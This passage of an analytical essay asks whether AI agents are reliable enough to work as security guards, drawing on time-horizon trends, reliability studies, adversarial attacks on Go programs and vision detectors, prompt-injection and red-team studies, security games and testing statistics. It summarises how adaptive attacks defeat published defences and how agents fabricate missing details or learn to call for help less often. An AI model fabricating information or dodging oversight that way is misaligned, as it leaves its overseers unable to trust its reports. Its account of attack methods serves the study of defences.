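On all three curves, each extra nine beyond 99% takes about the same time. At the current pace, that is 12 months with a constant hazard rate and 20 months on the Weibull curve. The equal spacing matches Karpathy's rule for self-driving cars. His pace at Tesla was 20 to 30 months per nine, a range that includes the 23 months implied by a constant hazard rate at the old doubling time. The agreement could be a coincidence, but the Tesla figure comes from machines that operated on real streets.

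The doubling time matters about as much as the choice of curve. The more pessimistic Weibull curve at the current pace gives an earlier date for 99% than the constant-hazard model at the old pace. But the current pace may not last. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the recent speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so developers can train AI by trial and error. *METR Time Horizons* expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training took up a large share of spending on computing power. However, the METR author thinks there is a good argument that growth will eventually become faster than exponential, because a truly general AI could handle tasks of any length.

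### How firm the starting figures are

The doubling time is the most robust input. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis in November, allowing for errors in the human task times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain. If METR's testers were all unusually fast or slow, by as much as individual people differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current pace.

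Uncertainty about a single AI can be much larger. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra reported in March. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress. METR had few very long tasks then, and had often guessed how long people would need for them.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they get longer for people. They mostly do, but difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes, the range that includes the 14-minute figure. If an AI's success rate in that range is close to 99%, a tiny change in performance could move its 99% horizon between two minutes and 30, in either direction.

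Instead of setting a fixed percentage, an employer could require an AI to be as reliable as a person. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* applies this standard to METR's data. It defines the horizon as the longest task on which an AI is still more reliable than METR's human testers, whose success also falls with task length. The fitted curves for Claude Opus 4.5 and for people are almost parallel, so they cross only at 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. If properly motivated people would do twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon drops to 36 minutes. The post warns against taking the 444 billion figure literally. Its method still suits a guarding job better than a fixed percentage if the aim is to match the current staff, but the accuracy of the result depends on the record of how reliable those staff are, which few employers have.

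### Why a night watch is not one long task

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some work in network defence resembles them, such as tracing how an attacker got into a server, but a camera operator's work does not. According to the METR author, horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because of the AI's poor vision. If horizons for watching a camera feed were shorter by the same factor, every date above would come 19 to 24 months later at the current pace. Those measurements date from 2025, and the gap may have changed since.

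In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin stresses other differences that METR acknowledges: a computer can score every task, none involves another agent who might compete with the AI, and few penalise mistakes. All three make the tasks easier than guarding against a burglar. The November update also found AI weaker at judgement than at coding. Naam reports that the 80% horizon on real work inside OpenAI and Google was measured in minutes.

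But the time horizon may also make guarding look harder than it is. METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because the problems don't depend on each other. For the same reason, it doesn't count searching a very large amount of material for a few rare items as one long task. Most of a night watch is a search of this kind. An AI that checks a camera once a minute through a 12-hour night makes 720 short judgements, and it can make nearly all of them without remembering the others.

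Reliability then depends on the error rate per judgement, which affects false alarms and misses differently. False alarms add up over the night. If the AI wrongly flags 1% of harmless scenes, it raises about seven false alarms before morning. For 99 nights in 100 to pass without one, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless scene in 72,000. But if an intruder appears in just one scene, the chance of a miss is the AI's error rate on that scene, however many others it judges that night. That rate should not rise over the 12 hours if the AI judges each scene afresh, whereas a person gets less attentive, as Mackworth's volunteers did.

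Assessing an alarm takes an operator 45 seconds in the model by Bandlow and colleagues. An AI with a 50% horizon of 16 hours already has a 99% horizon longer than that on all three curves, though only just on the Weibull. Its 99.99% horizon is still shorter than 45 seconds on every curve. At the current pace, that horizon would reach 45 seconds in early 2027, late 2027 or the summer of 2029, depending on the curve, roughly three years before AI could do a 16-hour task that reliably.

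Those earlier dates are not a sound basis for planning a site's defences. Task length is a fair guide to difficulty in software, where longer jobs usually involve more steps, but a poor guide to how hard it is to tell whether a shape in the rain is a person. An operator may settle that in two seconds or never. Hamilton also argues that even the best systems keep a small rate of random error however easy the task, and the curves leave this out. If an AI gets one judgement in 1,000 wrong at random, making the judgement shorter won't raise its reliability to 99.99%.

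Some guarding tasks are long, however. A burglar may test a fence three times in one night, and an attacker inside a network may wait weeks between steps. To catch them, an AI has to connect events that look harmless individually, and an early mistake can distort its later judgments. The officers at Y-12 made this kind of mistake when they took the hammering for maintenance work. An AI that remembers the night's earlier events could do the same, but one that judges each scene separately would miss the pattern.

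A site can measure its own trend on the short decisions by counting errors per alarm for each new model. A control room with 1,000 alarms a day would see enough harmless ones within a few months to estimate a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, but it would need staged attacks to measure how often the model misses an attack.

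## Do gains on tests become steadier behaviour at work?

A time horizon measures how often an AI succeeds. An employer also needs to know whether an AI guard would act the same way tomorrow night, and whether it would call for help when it was likely to be wrong. Two AIs with the same success rate can differ greatly on both.

### Four dimensions of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. They tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the AI handles customer service for an airline, changing bookings and issuing refunds under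 the company's rules.

| Dimension | Question | Test | Example of failure at a post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the AI behave the same way each time? | Run every task five times | It challenges a stranger on Monday and ignores an identical one on Tuesday |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Reword the instructions five ways, make tools fail with a 20% chance, change data formats | It stops checking badges after a manager rephrases its orders |
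| Predictability | Does it know when it is likely to be wrong? | Ask how confident it is after each task | It dismisses a real alarm and reports that it is 95% sure |
| Safety | How bad are its failures? | Have another AI look for broken rules and grade the harm | It unlocks a vault to let a cleaner out |

The study has twelve measures in all. For a guard, the most important is probably outcome consistency, which shows whether an AI that succeeds at a task once will succeed at it again. If *p* is the share of a task's five runs that succeed, outcome consistency is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all *T* tasks:

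*C* = (1 ÷ *T*) × Σ(2*p* − 1)²

Suppose two AIs assess each of five kinds of alarm five times. The first always gets three kinds right and two wrong, so its *p* is 1 or 0 for each kind and its consistency is 1. The second gets every kind right three times out of five, so its *p* is 0.6 and its consistency is (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04. Both are right 60% of the time. But a supervisor could make the first AI useful by sending the two kinds it gets wrong to a person, whereas the second could be wrong about any kind of alarm.

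A high score does not show that an AI performs well, since one that fails every time also scores 1. Five runs are also too few to measure the reliability that a high-stakes post needs, because an AI that fails at random one time in ten would still get all five runs right on 59% of tasks.

### What improved and what barely did

The overall score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only slightly across models released over 24 months. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the clearer structure of τ-bench's customer-service tasks may make steady behaviour easier, though they don't rule out other causes. If they are right, a gate with a written rule for every kind of visitor would suit an AI better than a lobby where the guard has to use common sense.

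Newer models were clearly better calibrated, meaning that answers they gave with 80% confidence were right closer to 80% of the time. They also broke fewer rules, such as checking a customer's identity. Most of the remaining violations did minor or moderate harm, and the most common were wrong charges or refunds.

The safety score multiplies the chance of a violation by its average severity, with minor harm weighted at 0.25 and serious harm at 1. An AI that does serious harm in 1% of tasks gets the same score as one that does minor harm in 4%. The study reports safety separately from the overall average because rare disasters would barely change that average. An employer would also need to set a separate limit for each kind of harm, because treating many visitors well doesn't make up for shooting one.

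Consistency barely improved. Models that could solve a task often failed it on another run. They tended to take the same kinds of action each time, but in a different order. The order can matter a great deal in guarding. If an AI calls the police before checking the access log, armed officers may already be on their way by the time it checks. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so, perhaps because they can solve a problem in more ways.

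The models handled tool failures and new data formats well, but many did worse when the same instructions were reworded. A site manager should therefore retest an AI guard after any edit to its orders, even if the rules stay the same.

Progress was also poor on discrimination, which here means being less confident about wrong answers than about right ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee it. Suppose an AI assesses 1,000 alarms, gets 900 right, and reports 90% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the 100 wrong answers. A person with time to review 200 alarms would catch about 20 of the errors by picking at random. If the AI had been least confident about the alarms it got wrong, the same 200 reviews could catch all 100.

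Discrimination, or how well a model's confidence separates its successes from its failures, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The models also rated their confidence only after finishing the task, but an AI guard needs to assess its confidence before it locks a door or fires a weapon.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on how AI agents fail, describes related weaknesses. One of the papers found that models tended to make up a plausible value when a request lacked necessary information, instead of asking for it. The equivalent in a control room would be assuming that an unannounced contractor had permission to be on site. Another found that web agents with 40–50% success on short tasks could fall below 10% when the same task came after a long history of other activity,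 mainly because they lost track of the goal. That is a reason to have an AI guard judge each alarm without the history of earlier ones, although it would then miss patterns across alarms. Many of the 27 papers tested models that are now well out of date, so their failure rates matter less than the kinds of failure they found.

### Would a capable enough AI be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge the objection that, with enough capability, a separate measure of reliability would be redundant. The mathematics supports this objection for consistency. If an AI's average success rate is *A*, its outcome consistency is at least (2*A* − 1)². At 99% success the minimum is 0.96, so an AI that almost always succeeds must also be consistent.

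Below that level, the success rate doesn't determine consistency. At 75% success, consistency can be anywhere from 0.25 to 1. Even at 99%, an AI could be as confident about its errors as about everything else, so its confidence wouldn't help a supervisor find them.

The objection also depends on what the success rate covers. When threats are rare, an AI can miss many of them and still have high overall accuracy. High capability would therefore guarantee steady behaviour towards intruders only if the AI succeeded on 99% of threats, not just 99% of everything it sees. The objection is right about a nearly perfect guard, but it does little to help an employer decide whether a guard is nearly perfect.

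How quickly reliability improves as capability grows probably depends on what developers train for. Rabanser and colleagues think that calibration and safety may have improved because companies deliberately worked on them. If so, consistency could improve quickly once customers demanded it, and the trend of the past two years would be a poor basis for predicting the next two.

Software around the model can also help. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a test of planning trips under many constraints, in which GPT-4 succeeded only 0.6% of the time. Stronger reasoning models reached about 10%, and adding separate programs that checked the plans raised the best result to about 65%. A guarding system could likewise use ordinary software to check badge numbers and opening hours before a door unlocks, but such software can't determine whether someone at the fence is sheltering from the rain.

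The study has other limits. It used only two sets of tasks and one software setup for each, and an AI judged whether the models had broken any rules. It tested how models handle accidents but not deliberate attacks. It also predates GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

Mistakes in a test can also distort its results. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. With the faulty tasks included, models looked more overconfident than they were, because the answer key marked some correct answers wrong. A site that tests an AI against the site's alarm log could also mark correct answers wrong if guards had recorded real intrusions as false alarms.

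### How often agents succeed at real work

AI companies have begun to publish how often their agents succeed at tasks their own staff give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and left out the uncertain ones. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But someone had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

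OpenAI's November update, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), reported how often agents succeeded on their own. On tasks of two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The work closest to guarding was probably monitoring training runs, where agents watch for trouble while a new model trains. They succeeded at that 79% of the time, compared with 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The report doesn't show how many of the monitoring failures, about one task in five, were missed problems.

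TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reported that work can look finished but contain mistakes that people have to correct. If the classifier missed some of these mistakes, the true success rates are lower than reported.

Naam estimates in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark trends would predict roughly nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and six hours for Google (41 times as long). He estimated the Google figure from a chart that the company released with its Gemini Argon model. The chart covers a single period, so it can't show whether Google's agents are improving.

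OpenAI's own figures allow a rough check on the 16 minutes. Between its two groups of tasks in October, the log-odds of success fell by about 0.46. If the middle of the shorter group is about 2.8 hours, METR's log-logistic curve puts 80% success about 3.4 halvings below it:

2.8 hours ÷ 2^3.4 ≈ 16 minutes

This matches Naam's figure, but it extrapolates a long way from two data points. If the rate on the shorter tasks had been 45% or 47% instead of 46%, the answer would have been 12 or 21 minutes. The same calculation for March gives 13 minutes, so the 80% horizon may hardly have changed, while the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to more than two hours. On these crude estimates, agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

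Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for vague or impossible requests and broken tools, since those failures weren't the AI's fault. That is fair when judging the AI's ability, but a guard has to deal with vague orders and broken equipment, as the officers at Y-12 did. OpenAI's lower, unadjusted figure is therefore the better guide for guarding.

### The case against Naam's reading

Part of the gap arises because the test and work horizons are based on different people's speeds. METR times skilled people who are new to a task, and Naam accepts that a specialist may be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for a full tenfold difference would shrink the gaps from 33-fold and 41-fold to about three- and fourfold. If horizons on real work doubled every three and a half to four months, as METR's do on tests, the remaining gaps would close in roughly six to eight months.

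Naam argues that performance at work has improved much more slowly than test scores. But the tasks may have become harder. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were handing over longer and more complex work, so a model could improve while its success rate stayed flat. Changes in the tasks could also make improvement look larger than it is. OpenAI warned that part of the measured gain may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

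Agents can speed up research without being reliable, which is the best reply to Naam. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to match what the others achieved in eight. In an OpenAI survey that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the company's newest internal model to a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model.

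METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, but such a speedup doesn't require agents that can work unchecked. The finding is also hard to assess because it rests on well-specified tests and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported.

This reply is a good defence of short forecasts for AI research, but it doesn't apply to a guard working alone. A researcher can throw away a failed attempt and try again, and often needs just one success, while a guard facing five intruders over several years needs to succeed against all five. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time, independently on each attempt, it has a 99.97% chance of at least one success in five attempts, but only a 33% chance of succeeding in all five.

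### Judgement without quick feedback

Agents are weakest on tasks where nobody can quickly tell whether they were right. For the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reported. METR's earlier *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that where progress was easy to check, agents finished software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they did much worse when they needed strategic judgement or had to work out what an opponent would do.

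Designing a test is very different from watching a gate, so these results don't show that an AI would misjudge a stranger. But feedback is poor in both kinds of work, and in guarding it is poor mainly for missed intruders. Someone who checks a false alarm may find a deer, but if the AI dismisses a real intruder who takes nothing obvious, perhaps nobody ever finds out. Developers could therefore use ordinary records to train an AI to raise fewer false alarms, much as they train coding agents on whether programs run. To reduce misses in the same way, they would need to stage a great many intrusions.

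The decision to call for help has the same problem. A needless call at 3 a.m. annoys a supervisor immediately, but supervisors notice that the AI should have called only if something goes wrong. An AI that learned from its supervisors' complaints would gradually call less often, whether or not it had become better at judging alarms. Asylon's operators in San Bernardino did much the same when they stopped reporting the gates staff kept leaving unlocked.

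## What changes when someone is trying to get past the guard?

METR and OpenAI publish success rates for tasks that weren't chosen to make the AI fail, whereas intruders look for conditions in which the guard will fail. They can study a site, rehearse elsewhere and choose which night to come, and they only need to succeed once.

### One blind spot is enough

Suppose an AI guard misses 0.1% of intruders who arrive in random ways, and makes the same mistake whenever the same situation comes up. Its misses then all come from about one situation in 1,000. Someone who has found such a situation will get through nearly every time, although the guard's average hasn't changed. If a share *q* of intruders have found one, the miss rate is about:

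*m* = (1 − *q*) × 0.001 + *q*

If a guard misses 0.1% of intruders in random cases, and one intruder in 100 has found a blind spot, it misses about 1.1% of intruders, eleven times the measured rate. The nuclear store in the earlier example could tolerate one miss in 10,000. Even if its guard caught everyone else, it would exceed that limit if more than one intruder in 10,000 knew a blind spot.

An intruder who doesn't know a way past the guard can search for one. If the guard stops 99.9% of random attempts, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999^*n*, which is 63% for 1,000 attempts and 95% for 3,000. Nobody could make that many attempts at a real gate without getting caught, but someone with a copy of the software could make them in private.

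*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI models to break their rules. Only about 3.4% of the attempts succeeded, but contestants got every model to misbehave in every way the contest targeted, so the low average did not mean that any of the models was secure.

### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

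The clearest experiments on systems that play well on average but badly in the worst case come from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, is far better than any person. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026, but only with a two-stone head start (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). Before the match, he said that winning an even game was "currently impossible" (International Business Times, *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*).

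In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat the Go AI KataGo. Go programs normally learn by playing against themselves, which builds all-round strength. This attacker learned only from games against fixed copies of KataGo, so it got better at exploiting KataGo's mistakes. It could check how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position but had no access to the network's inner workings.

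The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending games too early. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that blocked the trick, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

The researchers trained another attacker against the repaired program. This one lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at a setting much stronger than the best human players. Even when KataGo ran ten million search steps before each move, which can take more than an hour, the attacker won 72% of 50 games.

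The attacker beat KataGo, although it played Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo put its chance of winning above 99%, often until one move before it lost the ring of stones, so a supervisor who reviewed only its least confident decisions would have reviewed the wrong ones.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and, without a computer's help, used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The researcher won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. Years of excellent play against ordinary opponents were therefore poor evidence of how KataGo would do against someone looking for a flaw, and a guard's clean record is poor evidence for the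 same reason.

### Three attempts to defend it

KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. This nearly stopped the original attacker, but after further training the attacker won 47% of games against the patched program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested newer versions of this defence, along with two other defences, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). KataGo plays better with more search steps, and 64 per move are enough for superhuman play.

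| Defence | Against earlier attackers | Against attackers trained to beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Practise on known attack positions | Never lost to the original attacker | Lost 65% of games at 4,096 steps; a later version lost 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of finding an attack and training against it | Usually won more than 95% | Lost 42% at 65,536 steps |
| Build the program on a different kind of neural network | Lost 2.5% at 512 steps | Lost 78% at 65,536 steps |

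The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board* (2024), the researchers' own summary, reports that one attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 16 times as much. An attacker that started afresh against the nine-round defence won 81% of games at 512 search steps and 4% at 4,096.

Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much as training against them. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure. But most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring, which a person can explain to a beginner, and KataGo remained vulnerable to them even after training on many examples.

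It's hard to say how far this carries over to guarding. A Go attacker can play unlimited practice games against an exact copy of the program, and a single blunder can decide the game, whereas a site may have other layers of security behind the one that fails. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But Go should be one of the easier settings for defending an AI, because the rules never change and the program trains against an opponent from the start. The experiments don't measure how often an AI guard would miss a prepared intruder, but they are strong evidence that we can't infer this from its average success rate.

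### Cameras and agents under attack

Vision systems have the same problem. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested software that finds people in images, using a 100-point scale that rewards finding people and penalises false detections. A standard detector scored 86.4 on ordinary images but 0.2 when the people wore a disguise designed to fool it. Training on deliberately altered images raised its score against the disguise to 60.2, while ten other defences scored 6 or less. A different type of detector scored only 16.8 after the same training.

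These tests used computer-generated scenes, and the disguise's designers had full access to the detector. Poor printing and changing light make such disguises less effective in real life. But even 60.2 is far too low for a high-stakes post to rely on if an intruder might wear one.

Defences can also make a system less accurate when nobody is attacking it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 attack-resistant image classifiers with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 object categories, the most resistant model correctly classified 78.8% of normal images and 62.1% of images that an attacker had subtly altered. The best ordinary model classified 91% of normal images correctly. Some of that difference comes from the models' designs, but resistant models also scored 8.5 points lower on average than ordinary models of the same design. The newest resistant model in the comparison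 dates from 2024, so current ones may do better. Even a small loss of accuracy could mean many more false alarms at a gate where almost everyone is harmless.

An attacker can trick an AI agent by planting instructions in material it reads, such as an email. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most had found failure rates near zero. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) likewise argues for testing a defence against attackers who know how it works, because other tests can make it look safer than it is.

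The most promising defences limit what an agent can do after someone has fooled it. *AutoDojo* (2026), a test that repeatedly adapts its attacks to the defence, found that two systems defended best. Both restrict which sources an agent may use for the details of an action, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. A site could similarly build a door that opens only for people on the access list, whatever a visitor tells the AI at the desk. This wouldn't help a camera detect someone climbing the fence.

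### A weakness that works on every copy

Since a trick that fools one copy of an AI will usually fool the rest, an attacker can afford to spend far more on finding it. If finding a blind spot costs $1 million, it isn't worth doing to steal $50,000 from one warehouse. But if 1,000 such warehouses use the same AI, a thief could use the blind spot to steal $50 million.

Buying from different suppliers helps less than it might seem, because attacks developed against one system can also work on others. The Go attacker trained only against KataGo also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but amateurs could beat the same attacker. People who understood the ring trick did much better, using it to beat several other programs. Attacks from the public contest also worked on models that had not taken part, including Gemini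 2.5 Pro.

### The attacker has AI too

Better AI also helps the people looking for blind spots. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), an AI built to test other agents succeeded about 37% of the time in its first round of attacks on customer-management tasks. It kept revising the attacks, and by the tenth round it succeeded nearly every time.

Extra nines of reliability can therefore add less security than they appear to. Suppose a new model cuts the share of situations in which the guard fails from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. If better tools let attackers make 10,000 attempts with the resources that 1,000 used to take, their chance of finding a blind spot is still about 63%. The guard is no more reliable against these attackers, even though it is ten times as reliable against ordinary intruders. The dates extrapolated earlier from METR's trend don't account for this, so they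 are probably too early for posts that attract capable attackers.

The owner can use the same tools as the attacker and has some advantages. The owner can keep the software private, limit how often anyone can try it, and call the police after the first failed attempt. Better AI helps an attacker who gets only three attempts much less than one who can rehearse on a copy. The owner can also look for blind spots first, but needs to find every one that an attacker might, because the attacker needs only one that still works.

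*PIPETTE* (2026) found that training on a larger number of successful attacks doesn't necessarily produce a better defence, since many can be rewordings of the same strategy. The researchers trained small models on attacks from two automated testers. Switching from one tester's attacks to the other's raised one model's failure rate against unfamiliar attacks from 27.5% to 47.5%. Someone who stages intrusions to train a guard should therefore vary the approach, not just repeat what worked.

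### Bribes and patches

Human guards are vulnerable to a determined attacker, who can bribe them, threaten their families or turn up in a convincing uniform. An AI has no debts or family, which is an advantage where the main danger is an insider. But a criminal could instead bribe the technician who maintains the AI, and AI agents can evidently be deceived too. If the same technician maintains the AI at 50 sites, one bribe may compromise much more than bribing a single guard would.

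A supplier can fix a weakness in every copy of an AI guard at once. In the game of Go, repairs worked well against attacks the defenders had already seen. But the supplier has to learn about the weakness first, and a thief who stole unnoticed has good reason to keep it secret. Suppose attackers discover one serious weakness a year and the supplier takes a month to fix it. The site is exposed about 8% of the time, but an attacker who knows about the weakness will come during that month.

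An update can also undo earlier progress. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that adaptive attacks succeeded 5.8% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.7% against its successor, Fable 5. After a minor update to Fable 5, the rate rose to 8.2%. Fixed attacks almost never worked, so a site that only reran its old tests could easily have missed the increase.

### Patrols that nobody can predict

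A guard can also keep an attacker from planning. Suppose one guard protects a vault containing $300,000 and a loading bay containing $200,000. The guard can be at only one each night and stops any thief who comes there. A thief has watched the site for months and knows the guard's habits, but not where the guard will be tonight.

Let *p* be the chance that the guard is at the vault. The thief can expect to steal $300,000 × (1 − *p*) from the vault or $200,000 × *p* from the loading bay. The guard does best by making the two equal:

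300,000 × (1 − *p*) = 200,000 × *p*, so *p* = 0.6

| Guard's schedule | Thief's best target | Expected loss per attack |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate nights | Vault, when the guard is at the bay | $300,000 |
| Always at the vault | Loading bay | $200,000 |
| Toss a coin each night | Vault | $150,000 |
| Vault with a 60% chance | Either | $120,000 |

The owner could publish the 60% figure without making the site less safe, as long as each night's choice stayed secret. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other observes it and responds.

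In August 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a program that randomized the schedule of police checkpoints on the roads into the airport and, later, of dog patrols. According to *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, airport security experts estimated how much harm an attack on each target would do. The program then calculated how often to cover each target to best defend against several types of attacker, and drew a random schedule using those probabilities. For example, if there were two checkpoints for two valuable roads and a less important one, it might cover both valuable roads 70% of the time and each of the other pairs 15% of the time.

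The police had previously alternated their checkpoints, which is the worst schedule in the two-target example. People are bad at being random even when they try. Officers could override ARMOR if they had specific intelligence, but it warned them when an override conflicted strongly with the calculated odds.

In the model's own scoring, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule did better than six sent to terminals with equal odds. If the model is right, weighting the odds helps, but this result doesn't show that the airport became safer. Police made several arrests at ARMOR's checkpoints, mostly of people bringing weapons in by car, but Pita and colleagues note that this was not a controlled experiment. The police kept using the program for ten years. In *AI for Social Impact* (2020), ARMOR's makers said that evaluation was not easy because attacks were so rare. Later systems scheduled US air marshals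 and Coast Guard patrols, and researchers ran controlled field trials on the Los Angeles Metro, according to *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016).

The calculation also depends on what attackers know. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) acknowledges legitimate doubts that the model fits every case. An attacker who never watches the site won't respond to the odds that a guard will be at a given spot, and one who can see a robot leave its kennel knows more than those odds. The robots in San Bernardino stayed indoors when it rained, and randomizing their routes would not have made up for that predictable gap.

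An AI guard could follow a random schedule more faithfully than a person, who gets tired and takes shortcuts. But randomising the schedule only hides where the guard will be. If the thief knows how to get past the guard at the vault, the expected loss is $300,000 on any schedule. The owner could also choose at random between two AI models each night. The thief would then succeed half the time instead of every time if he had prepared for only one model and the other would catch him, but the random choice wouldn't help if both models had the same blind spot.

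## Can reliability be shown before deployment?

Finding and repairing blind spots makes a guard better but doesn't show how often it still fails. The owner could estimate the failure rate by staging intrusions and counting the misses. For a high-stakes post, the main obstacle is the large number of intrusions this takes.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a guard misses a share *ε* of intruders and that each trial is independent of the others. The guard then has a (1 − *ε*)^*n* chance of getting through *n* trials without a miss. If that chance is under 5%, a clean record would be an unlikely fluke, so testers can reject a miss rate that high with 95% confidence. The number of clean trials they need is:

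(1 − *ε*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *ε*) ≈ 3 ÷ *ε*

If a system completes *n* trials without a miss, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from ln(0.05), which is about −3. Showing 99% reliability therefore takes about 300 trials without a miss, 99.9% takes about 3,000, and 99.99% takes about 30,000.

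Short demonstrations prove very little. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) calculates that an AI agent that completes ten runs without a failure could still fail up to 25.9% of the time. Any failure during testing also means more runs are needed. In *CORE-RL* (2026), showing with 90% confidence that a simulated robot failed less than 5% of the time took 45 runs if none failed, 77 if one did, and 105 if two did.

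To pass reliably, a guard has to be much better than the target. One that misses 0.5% of intruders, half the limit for 99% reliability, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a miss. Even one that misses 0.1% has only a 74% chance. But a guard that misses exactly 1% will pass about one time in 20, so a supplier who ran the test 20 times would probably get at least one run with no misses and could report only that run. The owner should fix the number of trials in advance or use a method that stays valid however often the testers check the results. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method for deciding when to stop looking for new kinds of failure.

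### Waiting for real attacks

Real intruders would be the most realistic test, but they come far too rarely. The table uses the attack rates from the earlier examples.

| Site | Real attacks | Reliability to show | Clean trials needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 2 a year | 90% | 29 | About 15 years |
| Gate | 1 every 100 days | 99% | 299 | 82 years |
| Gate | 1 every 100 days | 99.9% | 2,995 | 820 years |
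| Nuclear store | 1 every 100 years | 99.99% | 29,956 | 3 million years |

Pooling data from many sites helps show how reliably an AI handles common crimes. If 1,000 warehouses used the same AI, they would have about 3,000 burglaries in 18 months. But the warehouses would already be relying on the AI by then, and its record against burglars would be little evidence of how it would handle a team trying to steal uranium.

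*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same formula to self-driving cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars did no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

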